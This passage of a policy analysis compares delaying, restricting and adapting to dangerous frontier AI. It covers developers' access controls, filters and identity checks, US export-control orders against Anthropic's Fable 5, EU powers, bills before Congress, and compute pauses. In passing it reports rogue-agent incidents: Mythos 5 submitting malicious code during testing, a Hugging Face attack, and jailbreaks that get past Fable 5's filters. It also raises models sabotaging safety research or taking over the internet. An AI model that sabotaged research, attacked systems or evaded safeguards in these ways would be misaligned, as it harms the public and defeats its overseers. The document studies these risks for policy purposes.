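| Delay alone | 256 | 1,696 | 256 |
| Delay and adaptation | 161.6 | 593.6 | 161.6 |

When the damage is permanent, restriction becomes a better choice than adaptation, because damage from the early months lasts longest and the defences are not ready until month 8. Even the 10% of harm that gets past the restriction becomes serious, so adaptation now works better combined with delay than with restriction.

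If the harm comes from the company's own use of the model, restricting customers is worse than doing nothing, because they lose the model's benefits and the harm stays the same. Delay with adaptation is best in that case. But if the harm also stays inside the company, for example because the model sabotages safety research, outside defences don't help either, and delay alone is best, at 256.

Delay looks good in this table partly because the table assumes that no rival builds an equivalent model in the meantime. If a rival released one on the original date, the company's delay would prevent none of the harm from customers. The table also leaves out catastrophes that nobody survives. If one happened in month 3, defences ready in month 8 would not help.

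### Where the main positions disagree

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would put adaptation first. *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) describes resilience as the overarching approach to catastrophic risks. They also warn that drastic measures to control superintelligent AI could make things much worse if AI behaves like earlier technologies.

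*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) objects that keeping dangerous capabilities scarce relies on a single chokepoint, with no further defence once somebody gets past it, whereas resilience spreads defences across society. It argues that policymakers can either invest heavily in resilience now or be forced into extraordinary measures later, which would be more burdensome and less effective. This is a good argument against relying on restriction alone, and the worked example supports it. It is weaker where defences take years to build and one successful attack could kill a great many people.

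The main factual question for this position is whether AI progress will suddenly accelerate. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) write that human and organisational change, more than progress in capabilities, will limit how fast AI transforms society. They want a broad set of defences, with alignment as one part and resilience at the centre. But in *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) says the normal-technology framework holds only until some discontinuity, which recursive self-improvement (AI building more capable AI) could cause. If capabilities began to jump every few weeks, institutions might not have time to adapt to one jump before the next.

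Dario Amodei thinks this acceleration has begun, and wants both better safeguards and a slower pace. In his September essay, he wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was getting better at building its successors. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, misaligned agents could be able to take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

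The evidence for an acceleration is mixed. Fist and Khan note that Anthropic's own results for its Mythos models suggest a new, steeper trend, while the research group Epoch AI's independent index showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026. In November, *The Epoch Brief* reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had beaten the index's earlier trend. One result does not establish a lasting change or show that AI's work on AI caused it.

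In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still opposes a full pause, calling it "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and because the benefits are so large. He also believes that developers can build AI safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. In his view, developers can make the risk of disaster very small with the right choices.

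This position depends heavily on how quickly alignment research can succeed. In September Amodei wrote that even an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. He thinks the time is more useful now than in 2023, when models were too weak to show the faults that researchers need to study. Amodei runs a company that sells frontier models, so he has a commercial reason to prefer policies that let development continue, although that does not make his estimate wrong.

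The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, thinks a slowdown of a year or two is far too short. Lifland (2026) writes in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown, even if AI speeds up the safety research. The United States leads China by far less than that, so a slowdown in one country could not provide enough time. The group therefore wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. It suggests, among other agreements, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit that also favours halting the race to superintelligence.

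If the talks failed because China was determined to race, the AI Futures Project would favor resuming development as slowly as possible without losing to China, so it shares part of Amodei's concern about authoritarian states. They differ mainly over how long alignment will take. A country with a two-year lead could use that time for alignment without falling behind if two years were enough, but it would need an agreement with its rivals if alignment took ten. Nobody has a good way to measure this in advance, because researchers have never aligned this kind of system.

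Fist and Khan propose a way to prepare without settling these disputes first. They want governments to specify which kinds of automated AI research would pose severe risks, and to slow only those if they arrive, while moving resources into safety research and resilience. People who expect no sudden acceleration would lose little by accepting such a threshold, since they don't expect AI to reach it soon.

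## How developers restrict who can use a model

A developer can restrict a finished model without a new law or an agreement with its rivals. OpenAI set the precedent in 2019 with GPT-2, a text generator that is very weak by today's standards. It published versions of the model in stages and shared it with selected partners, so that people had time to study each version before the next came out. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, thought such models might be good enough for disinformation or propaganda within a year or two. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from the British defence think tank RUSI, treats the restricted releases of 2026 as a continuation of this practice.

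### From no release to published weights

Developers have six main options, listed here from the most restrictive to the least.

| Option | What it prevents | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| No release | Misuse by customers and copying of the model's answers | Revenue, most outside testing and all benefit to the public |
| Vetted partners | Misuse by anyone the developer has not chosen | Help for the many defenders and researchers outside the group |
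| Identity-checked access | Anonymous misuse | Users' privacy, and users who cannot or will not prove who they are |
| General release with some requests refused or passed to a weaker model | Misuse that the filters recognise | Some legitimate work that looks like misuse |
| Full release through the developer's own service | Only repeated misuse, if the developer notices it and bans the user | Control over what customers ask for |
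| Published weights | Nothing, once people have copies | Any means of monitoring, filtering or withdrawing the model |

With the first five options, the developer keeps control of the model and can widen access and later narrow it again, but it cannot take back weights it has published. A developer therefore loses less by starting with narrow access if it is unsure how dangerous its model is.

Anthropic also lets some customers use a model's output without direct access to the model. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (Anthropic, 2026) argues that most of the risk comes from direct access, because a malicious user can steer the model towards an attack. Since August 2026, business customers have been able to use Mythos 5 to scan their code and suggest repairs, but they receive only the findings and cannot give the model other instructions. Many more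 defenders can benefit this way, though only for tasks that the product's designers planned for. A list of flaws would also help an attacker who scanned someone else's code, so it matters that Anthropic intends the scans only for code the customer owns.

### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said that it did not plan to release the model generally. Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software flaws that the developers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It had needed no human guidance to find nearly all of the flaws that Anthropic described in detail. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes how the company instead gave the model to organisations whose software many others depend on, so that they could repair flaws before attackers had a similar tool.

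The first group consisted of 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They were to use the model for defensive work, such as testing their own systems, and to share what they learned where they could. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits. Once the credits ran out, partners would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of text) the model read and $125 per million it wrote. The agreements included confidentiality terms, which partners had asked for because they feared becoming targets. Anthropic later changed these terms to let partners share important findings outside the programme.

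On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) put the new total at about 200. Anthropic also gave access to NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). Each new partner first had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

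By then, the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. But Anthropic also wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. The programme had reached at most about one in a thousand of them.

In October Anthropic opened a wider scheme that security teams can apply to. It has three levels of access, and Anthropic moved the Glasswing partners into one of them. The price has also fallen, so the main obstacle for many defenders is now the vetting. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists the November version at $8 and $40 per million tokens, about a third of the price of Mythos Preview.

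### OpenAI's identity checks

OpenAI relied more on checking who its users are. Under its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, which began in February 2026, individuals who prove their identity get fewer refusals when they do security work. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, explains that applicants submit a photo of a government identity document, which another company checks.

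On 14 April, a week after the Glasswing announcement, OpenAI said it was expanding its programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It also introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 trained to refuse less security work. This version can, for example, examine a compiled program for malicious code without the source code. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) says that it is not "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves".

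OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes how access levels differed by May. If a user asks for a working attack on a publicly known flaw to test a repair, the standard GPT-5.5 refuses and suggests safer tests. For a verified defender, GPT-5.5 writes the attack but will not run it against a live system. GPT-5.5-Cyber will also run it against a live system, but only for a smaller group that has passed stronger checks. OpenAI still blocks requests for help with acts such as stealing passwords or breaking into other people's systems.

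OpenAI intended GPT-5.5-Cyber to refuse fewer cybersecurity requests than GPT-5.5, not to be much more capable. The identity checks for GPT-5.5-Cyber therefore depend heavily on the standard model's safeguards, because anyone who jailbreaks GPT-5.5 gets much of the capability the checks are supposed to restrict.

Willison was not convinced that OpenAI's approach differed much from Anthropic's, since users who wanted the best tools still had to apply separately. The two companies' approaches have since become more similar. Anthropic now takes applications from security teams in general, and OpenAI keeps its most permissive models for a limited group.

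### One model in two versions

On 9 June Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for the public and Claude Mythos 5 for vetted users. Both use the same underlying model, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Fable 5 has filters that look for risky requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts at distillation. It passes these requests to an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. This happens in less than 5% of sessions on average, and Fable 5 notifies the user when it does, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*.

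Passing a request on instead of refusing it still gives a legitimate user an answer, while giving a malicious user no more than an existing public model could provide. The practice disadvantages people whose honest work resembles an attack. Dianne Penn, a head of product at Anthropic, said in Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) that the company was being deliberately cautious at launch and that Fable 5 might divert some legitimate security work.

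The public therefore got most of the model's benefits nine weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. But only the filters now separated the public version from one that Anthropic considered too dangerous to release. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* points out that if users can easily jailbreak Fable, it could also pose serious national security risks. Three days after the launch, a US government order led Anthropic to withdraw both versions temporarily.

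Anthropic kept the same arrangement for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November, but by the end of that month it was no longer willing to extend it to stronger models. Amodei disclosed in an essay that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse filters, which had delayed some launches. In *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, Johnson (2026) quotes him as saying the filters "were not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". The release pause is separate from the six-week training delay he announced in the same essay.

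The decision makes sense even if the filters have not got worse. If a filter misses one harmful request in a thousand, each miss does more damage when the model behind it is more capable. A developer that relies on filters therefore has to improve them at least as fast as its models, or hold the models back from general release.

### How long a restriction holds

Helen Toner, who studies AI policy at Georgetown University, uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability. A developer can end this buffer by releasing its model too early, but it cannot extend the buffer beyond the time its competitors take to release a model with the same capability.

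Leading American companies catch up with one another quickly. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei as saying they are "rarely more than a few months apart". OpenAI declared that Astra had reached its top cybersecurity threshold less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Astra's release did not end the buffer because OpenAI included safeguards, but the release of a similar model without them would have. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, and warned that some might release them without safeguards.

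Bengio and colleagues estimated that open-weight models lag less than a year behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (April 2026) found that this lag had been roughly constant on its index of overall capability, and that the gap between Chinese and American models had not changed much either. This is surprising because the companies that are behind have much less computing power. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Epoch AI thinks Chinese companies are unlikely to narrow the gap much in the next two or three years, because of export controls and the difficulty of making enough advanced chips in China.

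RUSI is more sceptical of these estimates and notes that some open models are approaching the frontier on cybersecurity tests. The estimates and RUSI's observation may both be correct, because an index of overall capability averages many skills, and a dangerous skill can spread to open models faster than the rest. Anyone planning defences should probably assume a buffer of several months rather than a full year.

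Distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers, is one reason followers keep up with so little computing power. It saves them much of the work of discovering how to produce those answers, and it requires fairly little text. Epoch AI estimates that about 4 billion tokens were enough to distil the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, and that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude.

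Distilled copies are imperfect, especially when they are small. DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8% on a mathematics competition test, while a distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%. Distilled models may also do well on tests but worse on other work. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation makes up for only part of a tenfold disadvantage in computing power. Distillation can save much more computing power if the follower wants only a narrow skill, which is worrying because an attacker may need only one.

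Holding a model back makes distillation harder. Suppose a follower needs 12 months to reproduce a capability by itself, but only five months once it can question the stronger model. These numbers are invented. If the developer opens access after *r* months, the buffer in months is whichever is smaller:

12 or *r* + 5

Opening access immediately leaves a buffer of five months, and waiting four months extends it to nine. Waiting longer than seven months gains nothing, because the follower reaches the same capability on its own in month 12. Filters that detect distillation can have a similar effect after release, unless followers find a way round them.

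Theft is a worse threat to the buffer, because a thief who has the weights does not need to train a model and can end the buffer the same day. Restricting customer access does not prevent theft, since the weights remain on the developer's servers. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that one purpose of Anthropic's training delay was to make its next model harder to steal.

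### Where restrictions fail

As a developer approves more users, the chance that one of them will let an attacker gain access increases. If each approved organisation independently had a 0.5% chance of doing so in a year (another invented figure), the chance of it happening at least once would be 22% with 50 organisations and 63% with 200. With 2,000 it would be almost certain. A developer that wants to reach hundreds of thousands of defenders has to assume that some attackers will also get access, and limit what they can do with it.

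Since June, OpenAI has required individual users of its most permissive models to protect their accounts against phishing. It also warns that it knows less about who is using a model, and for what purpose, when customers access the model through another company's platform. By default, Anthropic keeps users' inputs to Mythos models and the models' outputs for 30 days to check for misuse. Such monitoring may catch an approved user who turns out to be malicious, but possibly only after an attack.

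Attackers can also do a lot with models that anyone can buy. RUSI cites Anthropic's account of a Chinese state-sponsored group that built its own software around one such model and used it in late 2025 to automate most of an operation against about 30 targets. RUSI argues that attention to the newest models can distract from software like this, from the skill of the people using it, and from basic security measures that many organisations still lack.

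Restricting customers does not prevent harm during internal use, as the Hugging Face attack showed. Vetting would not have stopped Mythos 5 from submitting malicious code in July either, because almost any vetting process would have approved the tester, AISI. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents, one of which involved Mythos 5. A developer can also restrict its own staff's access. Amodei says that Anthropic limited the internal use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. One drawback is that the staff who lose access may include the people working on safety.

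Another objection is that private companies now choose who gets protection. Axios reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview, and that security firms with access may build products that others cannot match. RUSI asks who sets the levels of access, by what published criteria, and what a rejected applicant can do. It adds that people outside the United States have very little say. The June withdrawal showed that even America's allies can lose a model overnight, and RUSI expects some governments to rely more on open-weight models as a result, which would weaken the restriction.

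Anthropic can reply that it chose partners by how many people an attack on them would harm, and that when a partner repairs widely used software, everyone who installs the update is safer. This is a good answer for operating systems and browsers, but a weaker one for a hospital with flaws in software that nobody else uses. Anthropic has suggested that an independent body might eventually take over large security projects like Glasswing, and OpenAI wants to automate its decisions using objective criteria. For now, both companies largely decide for themselves who qualifies.

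Axios also notes that selective access lets the companies limit the danger and still make money. That gives them a reason to exaggerate how dangerous a model is, but they would usually earn more by selling it to everyone. Anthropic moved quickly from Mythos Preview to Fable 5, which suggests that the pressure to release a model widely is stronger than the temptation to keep it exclusive.

Outside researchers have a harder time checking any of this. RUSI reports that some security researchers do not know what kind of access they have been given, and that there is no agreement on how much independent testers need. The EU's code of practice calls for "appropriate access" without defining it. Anthropic has since given METR, SecureBio and Accenture, testers it picked itself, "employee-like access" to its models, which should let them find problems that a customer could not. For researchers without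 access, the company published technical details of some flaws that Mythos Preview had found and that developers had already repaired. For many other flaws, it published a cryptographic hash, a kind of digital fingerprint. Once a flaw is repaired and Anthropic releases the details, anyone can check them against the hash to confirm that the company had them in April. This helps outsiders verify what the model found, but does not let them test the safeguards.

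## How governments block, limit or withdraw a model

A developer that restricts its own model can later lift the restriction, and its rivals need not adopt it. A government can impose restrictions on all developers, at least within its own territory, and has five main legal tools for doing so.

| Tool | Trigger | Who decides, and on what evidence | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before release | A model reaches a set level of capability or computing power | A regulator, from test results; the developer has to show that the model is safe enough | To a court, if the law allows it |
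| Order to restrict or recall | Serious risk, or a breach of the rules, in a model already on sale | A regulator, which has to justify the order | To a court |
| Export control | Foreign access that threatens national security | In the US, the Commerce Department, which need not publish its evidence | Mostly to the department itself |
| Ban on a use | The forbidden use, however capable the model | Legislators write the ban; authorities show that a product breaches it | To a court |
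| Age limit | A user below the set age | Legislators or a regulator, from evidence that a company's age checks are weak | To a court |

The Chinese government can already veto any AI product offered to its citizens, according to the James Madison Institute, a think tank in Florida. Age limits are the narrowest way to restrict a model. In December 2025 a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives advanced more than a dozen bills on online harms to children, according to Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*, and some would make companies check users' ages. Such checks may protect children from chatbots, but they don't prevent adults from using a model to attack a bank.

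US officials have the most freedom when they use export controls. Congress exempted these controls from most of the usual rules on court review, so a company that objects generally has to argue that officials exceeded their legal powers or violated the Constitution.

### How Washington took Fable 5 offline

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, has the director of the National Security Agency decide which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their cyber capabilities. Developers can then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Trump gave agencies 60 days to set this up. Under one clause, these provisions cannot be read as authority for mandatory licensing. According to an analysis in Just Security,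 Trump could not lawfully have created a licensing scheme without a statute anyway.

Anthropic launched Fable 5 a week later. A source close to the company told Axios that it had informed the government about the launch several times and officials had not objected (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). On the evening of 11 June Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called officials about a report in which its researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies called that evening or the next morning. Officials spent hours on 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. An Anthropic source told Axios that at 1 p.m. officials gave the company 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and did not explain the threat.

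The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to deny both models to every foreign national, including US residents and its own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off all users, who lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

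The government said it acted because hostile actors could jailbreak the models. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, sets out both sides' accounts. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, said that the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the technique consisted of asking Fable 5 to read some code and fix its flaws, and that it had found only minor, known vulnerabilities.

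Anthropic later ran the same tasks on weaker models. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could reproduce the one attack demonstrated in Amazon's report. These are Anthropic's own tests, but Katie Moussouris, a security executive to whom Anthropic had shown Amazon's report, told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of line with what the report contained.

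Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Commerce allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies on 26 June. Fable 5 stayed offline. Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. By then it had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also stopped more harmless programming requests. It had also promised the government earlier access to future models, and staff and computing power for testing them. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to CyberScoop.

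The order led to a tighter filter, but defenders had neither model while Anthropic built it. If Anthropic's tests are right, the filter blocked a technique that gave attackers nothing new.

### Whether access counts as an export

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company, without public consultation, that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Under US rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. Handing over a model's weights would probably qualify. Answering a customer's question is different because the customer never sees the weights or the source code.

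Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls the legal basis for the Commerce Department's order novel and uncertain. Commerce has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service that export rules do not cover. It could argue that giving foreign companies access to a model amounts to releasing it, because they can distil the model by querying it. But the essay notes that a determined engineer can also reconstruct source code from a compiled program, and the export rules on foreigners inside the country still exempt compiled programs. Commerce also relied on a provision about military intelligence users in certain countries, such as Russia and China, even though its order covered foreigners from every country.

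Rozenshtein finds the legal theory at least plausible on its face, but notes that the House passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that existing law does not clearly cover it. The company Legion Legaltech sued the government on 23 June. By the end of that week, attention had moved to OpenAI's next model.

### GPT-5.6 and the charge of licensing

Two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, the government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. A source told Axios that officials acted because the model had "Mythos-like" capability and they wanted to be sure of its safeguards. OpenAI's own tests had put GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version, below the company's "Critical"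 threshold for cybersecurity, so the government applied a stricter standard than the developer did.

OpenAI agreed and launched the limited version on 26 June. It sent customers' names to officials, who had to approve the customers before they got access. Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, report that the company objected to this kind of process becoming the "long-term default". It said it had accepted the limits because they were the best route to a wider release within weeks. The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July.

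Conner (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system in the Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions*, and makes the case at more length in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He argues that the administration now sets the standard a model must meet, decides who gets it early and tells the company when it may release it to the public, which together amount to licensing even though no single step does. OpenAI could in theory have refused, but the government had just forced a competitor's best models offline. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) also concludes that this is a de facto licensing system.

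The best evidence for this view is an administration official's statement to Axios in June that any model at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the administration. Calling this arrangement "licensing" may be too generous, since an applicant for an ordinary licence can usually read the criteria and appeal against a refusal.

### What the European Union can do

The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Companies can release a model without its approval, but the Commission can demand documents, test a model or appoint independent experts to test it. If the tests raise a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, it can require the company to reduce that risk and, where necessary, to restrict the model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The Commission may first open talks in which the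 company offers commitments. A company that does not comply risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and it can challenge the decision in the EU's courts.

A company in this position gets a much better chance to respond than Anthropic had in June. But the procedure is slower, which is a drawback if a serious jailbreak is already circulating online.

The EU bans some uses of AI. The latest ban began to apply on 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*). It covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material and "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs of people into fake nude images. Legislators added the ban to the AI Act through an amendment that took effect in July (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Fines for prohibited practices run up to €35 million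 or 7% of turnover.

To enforce such a ban, authorities have to show what an app does, but not how capable the underlying model is. This works for harms that come from a recognisable product but works badly for cyberattacks, because finding a flaw to exploit takes the same skill as finding one to repair.

### What a national block achieves

In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. It objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for training on such data and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy, then restored it on 28 April after adding an age check, clearer privacy information and a form that let people object to the use of their data. OpenAI could comply by blocking one country because a company can estimate a user's location fairly easily, but Anthropic could not because it had to sort people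 by nationality.

The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky measured one effect of the Italian block by comparing the work of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. Use of tools for bypassing internet blocks rose at the same time, which may explain part of the recovery.

In January 2026 Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines blocked Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, after people used it to make sexualised images of real women and children. In mid-January X, the social network that carries Grok, announced that Grok would no longer edit photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothes. Authorities in Britain and California had already opened investigations, so it is hard to say how much the blocks contributed to this decision. All three countries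 restored access by early February, after the company promised safeguards. Reuters reported in early February that Grok still produced sexualised images of real people in some of the news agency's tests.

In both cases the block was most useful as leverage over a company that wanted its users back. It gave weak protection, because anyone could get round it with a VPN, a service that disguises a user's location, and someone in another country could still make a fake picture of an Indonesian woman. A block gives even less protection against cyberattacks, since attackers can work from anywhere.

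### The bills before Congress

Congress could replace the improvised American system with a statute. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals under consideration in early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to set up tests for advanced models, allow the government to block dangerous ones, and leave stronger state laws in force. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported on a Senate draft that also included a blocking power but would override state AI laws.

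Anthropic had meanwhile circulated its own bill, which Politico published in October. The Next Web described the bill's contents in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

| Proposal | Who tests | How the government can block a model |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | It can block dangerous models, but sets no binding federal safety standards |
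| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Developers need approval before every release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | The Commerce Secretary can block a release, and can issue emergency orders almost at once |
| Anthropic's leaked draft | Evaluators who need no licence | Only by showing a court that a catastrophic risk is imminent |

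The proposals differ most in what happens when the evidence is unclear. MONITOR keeps the model off the market until the developer obtains approval, while Anthropic's draft lets it go on sale unless the government can persuade a judge to block it. If that draft had been law in June, Amazon's report would almost certainly not have been enough to stop Fable 5. This high bar protects companies from arbitrary orders, and Anthropic has recent reasons to want that protection. But a model may be too dangerous to release long before anyone can show that a particular catastrophe is imminent.

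Unlike the others, SAFE AI would have evaluators test models before a company used them internally, as well as before it sold them. A rule that covered only public releases would not have applied to the test that led to the Hugging Face attack.

All of these powers depend on having people who can do the testing. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that a release requirement will bind developers only to the extent that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing body, has the staff and tools to keep up with each new model. It adds that government testers could be faster and more independent than a private testing industry built from nothing, because they would have only about five frontier developers to cover. This argument favours SAFE AI's approach, but most of that bill would take effect only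 after 18 months.

None of the proposals is law, and only SAFE AI has a Republican backer. The executive branch continues to act without them. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body called the SI Force has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December.

### Secrecy, favouritism and published weights

The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August but has not published it. Outsiders do not know which models it covers or, as Conner points out, whether a company that takes part may still share its models with foreign governments. Officials have a fair reason to keep the tests secret, since a detailed cyber benchmark could help attackers. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests keeping the tests classified but publishing a threshold of computing power or capability, so developers can tell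 whether they are under review. A developer that failed the tests would still need some way to contest the result, perhaps before a judge who could see the classified evidence.

Favouritism is harder to rule out. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" earlier in the year, after the company refused to allow its models to be used for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suspected that the June order was a further attempt to punish the company. The restriction of GPT-5.6 two weeks later counts against this, because it suggests officials were worried about any model of that strength. Still, OpenAI received a request before its launch, while Anthropic received an order after customers had started using its product. The public record is consistent with both a sincere security concern and a wish to punish Anthropic.

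The danger exists whatever officials intended in June. The James Madison Institute warns that if a company cannot earn money from a model until the White House agrees, officials can demand concessions unrelated to safety, including over what the model may say. Conner imagines an administration giving one party's national committee early access before an election and refusing the other party's. He still thinks the president may need a power to restrict a model temporarily, provided that the government has to disclose when it uses the power and that courts can review that use. Those conditions would have made the June order easier to contest without preventing a quick response to a real emergency.

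A government cannot recall model weights once they are published. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still help, but only at the right chokepoints. To be sure of restricting a model, a government has to act before publication, which in the United States raises a free speech question. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) finds it unclear whether weights count as speech, but would build constitutional protections into any licensing system either way. According to *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026), a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government little room to regulate open-weight models.

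An American law also would not bind developers abroad. While Fable 5 was offline, anyone could have used Kimi K2.7 to repeat the demonstration in Amazon's report.

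## Ways to slow or pause development, and how much delay each buys

When a government blocks a model's release, the developer can still use that model to build a better one. Slowing development therefore requires limiting what the research depends on: the training runs, the computing power (compute) or the AI models that now do much of that research. Most proposals limit compute. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists several reasons for this, including that inspectors can measure compute and that only a few companies have enough of it. But people who want to pace AI have not agreed on what that would involve, as Leicht (2026) argues in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*. The main options are described below.

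| Instrument | What it holds still | What continues | How to check it | How to get round it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt to frontier training runs | Training of new frontier models | Experiments, better algorithms, use of existing models | Look for very large computing jobs | Prepare data and methods for the day the halt ends |
| Cap on training compute | The size of each run | Better algorithms, smaller runs | Audit the records of each run | Move work to stages that the rule does not count |
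| Cap or tax on research compute | A company's total experiments and training | Research with the compute that remains | Audit a log of every job | Label research as something else, or split the company |
| Minimum shares for customers and safety research | The share left for making models more capable | Sales, safety research | Auditors inside the company | Learn from customers' data, or buy data from a "customer" |
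| Waiting period | Use of the newest model in AI research | Research with the previous model | Auditors review what the model is doing | Call the research testing or safety work |
| Monthly risk limit | The estimated risk | Any work that keeps the risk below the limit | Outside assessors | Put pressure on the assessors |
| Moratorium on data centres | New construction | All work in existing centres | Watch building sites and permits | Build abroad, or put better chips in old buildings |

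### Halting or capping training runs

The best-known proposal for a pause is a 2023 open letter in which the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, asked for a six-month pause on models more capable than GPT-4. Pauses can differ in scope as well as length. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) describes one version that covers only frontier training runs and another that also covers small-scale capabilities research.

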